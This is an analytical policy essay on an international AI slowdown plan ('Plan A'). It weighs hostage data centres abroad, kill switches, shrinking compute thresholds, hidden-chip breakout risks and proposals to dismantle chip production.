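Plan A addresses this problem by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which their owners would destroy if the deal collapsed. Both countries would then rely on smaller reserves of chips at home, in roughly the same proportion to each other as before the deal. The summary of a podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, adds the option of letting each rival control kill switches in the other's data centres.

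Suppose the reserves at home are 1 per cent of a country's total. After the destruction, a given training run would take 100 times as long, and research would be ten times slower under Gan's square-root rule. That could lengthen breakout from months to years, without anyone having to bomb a rival's home territory.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. He also says Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. Stability could also break down in a crisis, when a government might hope to destroy its rival's computers while saving some of its own, and would fear that its rival had the same idea. Kill switches create a similar temptation. The arrangement is safest if both sides are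 sure that neither could gain an advantage, which requires accurate knowledge of the reserves and of any hidden chips.

An agreement can compensate for better algorithms by lowering its limits on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to forbid equally capable models. The reporting threshold would have to fall in proportion, from 10²² to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in under two hours. Inspectors would then have to watch a huge number of small computers. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but lower limits probably cannot keep up with better algorithms for long unless something also slows the research.

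If restrictions on research cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its former speed, the same fall in the limits could take 50 years instead of five. The post on cheating gives what it calls a gut estimate that removing the 500 most important researchers from frontier work would cut progress to about a third of its current rate. This assumes that humans still do most of the research. If AI systems can do it instead, watching 500 people would accomplish much less.

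A halt in research would also leave the parties unsure how far a secret project could have got, and so how much time they had to respond. One suggestion is to run a supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as a secret one might have, to see what it could achieve. MIRI's author has mixed feelings about this. It resembles the security tests in which companies hire people to break into their own systems, but it might lead the authorities to build what they were trying to prevent.

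### Dismantle the chips or let them multiply?

The parties could get the most time by destroying AI hardware. After the release of Plan A, a reader proposed that the United States and China destroy a large part of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need, and disperse the engineering teams. Governments would then mainly have to watch for new chip factories, which he thought much easier than policing algorithms. A country trying to break out would first have to rebuild the industry, which could leave time for even a slow response.

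One of Plan A's contributors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have no legal rivals ahead of it. He imagined that by 2040, a decade of work had made such a project's algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and that it was a few years away from automating AI research while the governments were still negotiating. He did not think either plan was obviously safer.

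Plan A lets compute grow because chips are easier to watch than ideas. If progress comes mostly from bigger data centres, a secret project cannot copy it by reading research papers. Extra chips would also let companies choose safer but less efficient ways to build AI. The risk is that the deal fails and the chips survive. If production grows fourfold a year, both sides could soon have many times the hardware they started with. With 64 times as many chips, a training run would take one sixty-fourth of the time, and research would go about eight times faster by the square-root rule.

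Another member of the team, who calls these chips "dry tinder", puts the risk that a secret project overtakes Plan A, or is on course to do so, at about 20 per cent. One of his co-authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. If the co-author is right, there is about an even chance that Plan A would need the data centres in Mongolia and Canada to be destroyed. A plan that depends on two rivals blowing up their most valuable machines during a crisis is riskier than one under which those machines no longer exist.

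One person who worked on the release of Plan A takes an intermediate position. He would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue, slowed by the shortage of chips. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. It would avoid most of the surveillance of researchers, but a project with hidden chips could use whatever they published.

The dispute over hidden chips depends partly on what people fear. Dismantling everyone else's computers increases a secret project's lead over its rivals but does not make its own chips faster. People who fear that the project's owner will dominate the world therefore have a good reason to want legal rivals well ahead of it. If the fear is instead that nobody can control a superintelligence, how soon the project could build one should matter more, and Plan A's published research could make that happen sooner. Plan A's defenders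 could answer that its legal AI systems might help find the project or defend against what it built, but this would require those systems to be under control themselves.
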